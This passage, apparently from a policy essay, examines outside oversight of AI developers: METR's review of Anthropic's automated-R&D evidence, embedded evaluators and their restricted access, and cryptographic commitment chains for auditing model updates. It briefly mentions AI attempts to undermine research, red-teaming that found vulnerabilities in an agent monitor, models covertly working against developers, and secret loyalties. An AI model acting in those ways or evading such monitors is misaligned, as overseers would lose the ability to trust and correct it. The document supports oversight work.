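They propose that developers file a new report whenever they significantly change how they use internal models, and at least every 90 days. For a company that cannot answer every question, they would prioritise four: which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, what safety measures it uses, and how much of the training process people review. The last would be especially useful for a self-improving system. If the share of changes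 that people reviewed fell from 90 to 40 per cent in three months, a regulator would know what to ask about without seeing any code.

The industry-wide totals that Chan and colleagues suggest publishing could hide a serious problem at one company. If four companies each report one attempt by AI to undermine research and a fifth reports 20, the public sees only the total of 24.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify any of these reports. They think developers have little incentive to lie, because a written record could be used against them later. That risk is a reasonable deterrent for a company whose staff talk to journalists and regulators, but a weak one for a programme that only ten people know about, because the truth might never come out.

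### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model it had built, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR then examined the evidence behind the claim. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains what it saw:

- an internal review of Anthropic's report
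- some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster AI progress
- the questions in a staff survey, and details of how Anthropic had followed up some of the answers
- material from an earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report and its answers to more than two dozen questions

Claude had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so the argument rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 49 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

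Five of the 16 employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to ask what they had meant, and METR thought this might have pushed their estimates down. One of them never directly answered that the chance was below 50 per cent, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. In the original version of the review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

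METR also criticised the survey's wording, which asked about capabilities that Anthropic did not "expect to see", and doubted that people can judge accurately how much AI helps them. It noted that Anthropic had argued only that Claude could not fully automate research, even though AI that ran every experiment while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously.

METR found that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because customers had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself, reviewers would have had no customer experience to draw on and would have had to rely on the company's evidence and whatever tests it let them run.

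METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections. One would state that a respondent had never directly answered the question, and the other would add the word "modest" to the report's description of the software improvements. METR prepared an updated review that dropped both objections. The corrections would change the wording but leave the survey as weak as before. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1 per cent.

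### Access that the company controls

Under the terms of the pilot, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's review or veto its publication, though it did neither. METR could have told readers about any redactions, and it was free throughout the process to say that a review was under way. If Anthropic had used its veto, people could still have known that a review existed and asked why it never appeared.

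The case shows that a company can invite a reviewer and accept an unfavourable verdict. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do if the verdict threatened an important product, and no evidence about companies that never invite a reviewer. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with its own staff, so a dishonest company could have misled METR.

Some of these weaknesses are easy to correct. In an earlier review of a report on sabotage, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. In the later review, it did not assess what Anthropic had left out. Every review could include such an assessment. METR also wants companies to be able to make redactions but not to have a general veto.

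Delay is harder to avoid. METR started on 6 March and delivered its two versions 52 days later, on 27 April. Neither version covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

Outside review also depends on someone requesting it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

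### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months, instead of reviewing a finished report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release come too late and miss the company's own monitoring and procedures. As an example of what closer access can achieve, Charnock and colleagues describe a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

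In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last objection is the strongest. More money and stricter rules on conflicts of interest could fix the first two problems, but the third weakens Amodei's comparison, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

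Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

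OpenAI took longer and offered less. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors.

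| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what staff tell it |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the company's monitoring | The first phase covers only that run |
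| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is much more than a customer sees, and it matters because auditors in an earlier experiment found a planted aim only when they had the weights and training data. But Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce has six weeks, and OpenAI approves its staff and decides whether to grant any request for more access.

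Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If employees without prior approval contact Apollo, its assessors must inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, so an employee who suspected her managers of hiding something would have good reason not to contact them. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

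The assessors did obtain the right to describe the limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency", and Transluce will publish what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. By 4 December, Apollo had already said publicly that OpenAI had narrowed its four-month pilot. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

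The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction for secret systems, because outsiders have no other way to learn about them. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings and could question the company's managers, but the public would have to trust it to do so.

### Access that the company cannot withdraw

A government agency can make the right to inspect a system a condition of buying it. Coglianese and Lampmann, in *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability*, recommend using contracts this way because officials don't have to wait for new legislation and can adapt the terms to each use. The benefits agency could require the vendor to admit an inspector of the agency's choice, keep every version of the model and let the inspector publish a summary. The vendor could not then withdraw access without breaking the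 contract. This works best when several vendors are competing, because a sole supplier can refuse the terms.

Courts can also compel access. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In such a case the state can demand documents and question employees under oath, and a judge decides what the company may withhold. But lawsuits are slow and usually begin after something has gone wrong.

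A company that publishes its system cannot control who examines it. Publication is often the best choice for a simple benefits formula, because claimants can check their own cases and rivals gain little. But publishing the weights of a model that can attack computer systems would give criminals the whole model, and nobody could recall the copies.

### Committing to a hidden rule

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Under their proposal, an agency could instead combine two cryptographic tools to prove that it fixed a rule in advance and applied it to everyone, without revealing the rule.

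The first tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The vendor puts the model and the suspension threshold into one file, m, and adds a long random number, r. It then publishes

c = H(m, r)

where H is a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 64 characters long. Changing one weight in the model produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that gives the same one. The vendor therefore cannot change the model later and claim that it had used the new one all along. The random number stops people from guessing the contents. Without it, anyone who knew that a file contained only a threshold between 0 and 100 could calculate all 101 strings and see which one matched.

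The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you want to prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You tell him whether he swapped them, and the two of you repeat the test. If the balls were identical, you would have to guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. He soon believes you, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. Cryptographers can construct similar proofs about calculations.

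The benefits agency could use both tools every week:

1. On Sunday, the vendor publishes a commitment to the coming week's model and threshold.
2. The agency scores the claims with that model.
3. Each person whose payment it suspends receives the data it used, the decision and a proof. The proof establishes that the model and threshold behind Sunday's commitment produce this decision from these data.
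4. Her lawyer's computer checks the proof without seeing the model.

If the vendor had used a harsher model for one claimant, it could not produce a valid proof for her. Two claimants could also confirm that the vendor had used the same model for both of them, because their proofs would refer to the same commitment.

People whose claims the agency wrongly approved will not ask for a proof, so somebody should also check a random sample of all decisions. The agency would first have to commit to every decision and then draw the sample, perhaps using the numbers from a public lottery. If 1 per cent of the decisions broke the rule, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. If the vendor had done favours for only ten people out of 100,000, even a sample of 1,000 would miss all ten about 90 per cent of the time.

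### A chain with one link per update

Kroll's method shows that the agency kept to one rule, but a self-improving system has a new rule after every update. The vendor could extend the method by linking its weekly commitments. For week n, it would calculate

Lₙ = H(Lₙ₋₁, cₙ, uₙ, tₙ)

Here cₙ is the commitment to the new version, uₙ to the record of how the vendor made it, and tₙ to its test results. A reviewer examines all three, digitally signs the link, and publishes it. The agency may not use a version until the reviewer has signed its link.

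Each link contains the one before it, so changing the record for March would change every later link, and anyone who had saved one of those links would notice. A year's links total about 3,300 characters, which would fit on a page or two of an official gazette. The public would learn from them how many versions the agency had used, when each one started and who had signed it, but not how any of them worked.

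A tribunal that heard an appeal nine weeks after a suspension could order the vendor to produce the March version and check it against the March link. If the vendor had deleted that version, the chain could not restore it but would prove that the vendor once had it, and the law could then presume that the claimant was right. A regulator could also use the chain to identify the version it had examined, whether its approval covered only that version or a process of change.

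The commitment must cover the update rule and the surrounding software as well as the weights. If a system changed itself every hour, it would need 8,760 signatures a year, too many for any reviewer to give carefully.

### What the proofs cost

Making a proof takes far more computing than making the decision. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that they could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights was computed correctly in under 15 minutes, using a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Researchers have been reducing these requirements quickly, so the time and size figures are probably too high for late 2026.

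If the agency used a model of that size, proving all 100,000 weekly decisions at 15 minutes each would take 25,000 hours of computing, or about 150 processors running day and night. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, each proof would cost 50 cents and the whole week $50,000. Proving only the 2,000 suspensions would cost $1,000 a week, which an agency of this size could afford. Proofs for the small models that many agencies use for scoring would cost much less.

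Runs on the largest models could cost much more. If the cost rose in proportion to size, a model 100 times larger would cost $50 per run, and an agent might need hundreds of runs to investigate one claim.

It is also much harder to prove that a vendor trained a model as it described. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years. For now, the chain must rely on a reviewer's judgement about how the vendor made each version.

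An inspector who is allowed to see the model doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs. She can calculate the string from the vendor's file, compare it with the published commitment, and run the claims again. This takes little more computation than scoring them the first time, although different hardware can change scores slightly, which matters for those very close to the threshold. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth using mainly when the vendor won't let any outsider see the model, or when claimants don't trust the inspector.

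### What the proofs leave open

A consistent rule can still be unfair. If the model suspended everyone who had moved house in the past year, every proof would be valid. The vendor could prove something narrower about fairness, such as that wrongful suspensions were equally common across 20 listed groups in a set of 10,000 test claims. But somebody outside the company would have to choose the groups and make sure the test claims resembled real ones. The proofs also don't check the claimant's data, so a model that correctly applied its rule to the wrong income would pass.

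The proofs also do not reveal a system's aims. A model with a secret loyalty would produce a valid proof every time, because the loyalty would be part of the committed file. An investigator who later discovered the loyalty could still use the chain to find the first version that had it and check who had signed its link. If the vendor's records listed the models that had produced the training data, she could also look for the loyalty's source.

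The signature proves only that somebody with the reviewer's key approved the link. The reviewer might not have read anything, or might depend on the vendor for most of her income. A regulator could test her diligence by secretly including two faulty updates among the 52 she receives each year, and stopping them before they reached any claimant. A reviewer who signed everything would fail at the first faulty update, while one who noticed half of all faults would have a 25 per cent chance of catching both. Even a careful reviewer might approve a fault that the vendor wanted to keep. To judge her independence, outsiders would need to know who chose her, who pays her, who can dismiss her and how many updates she has refused to sign.
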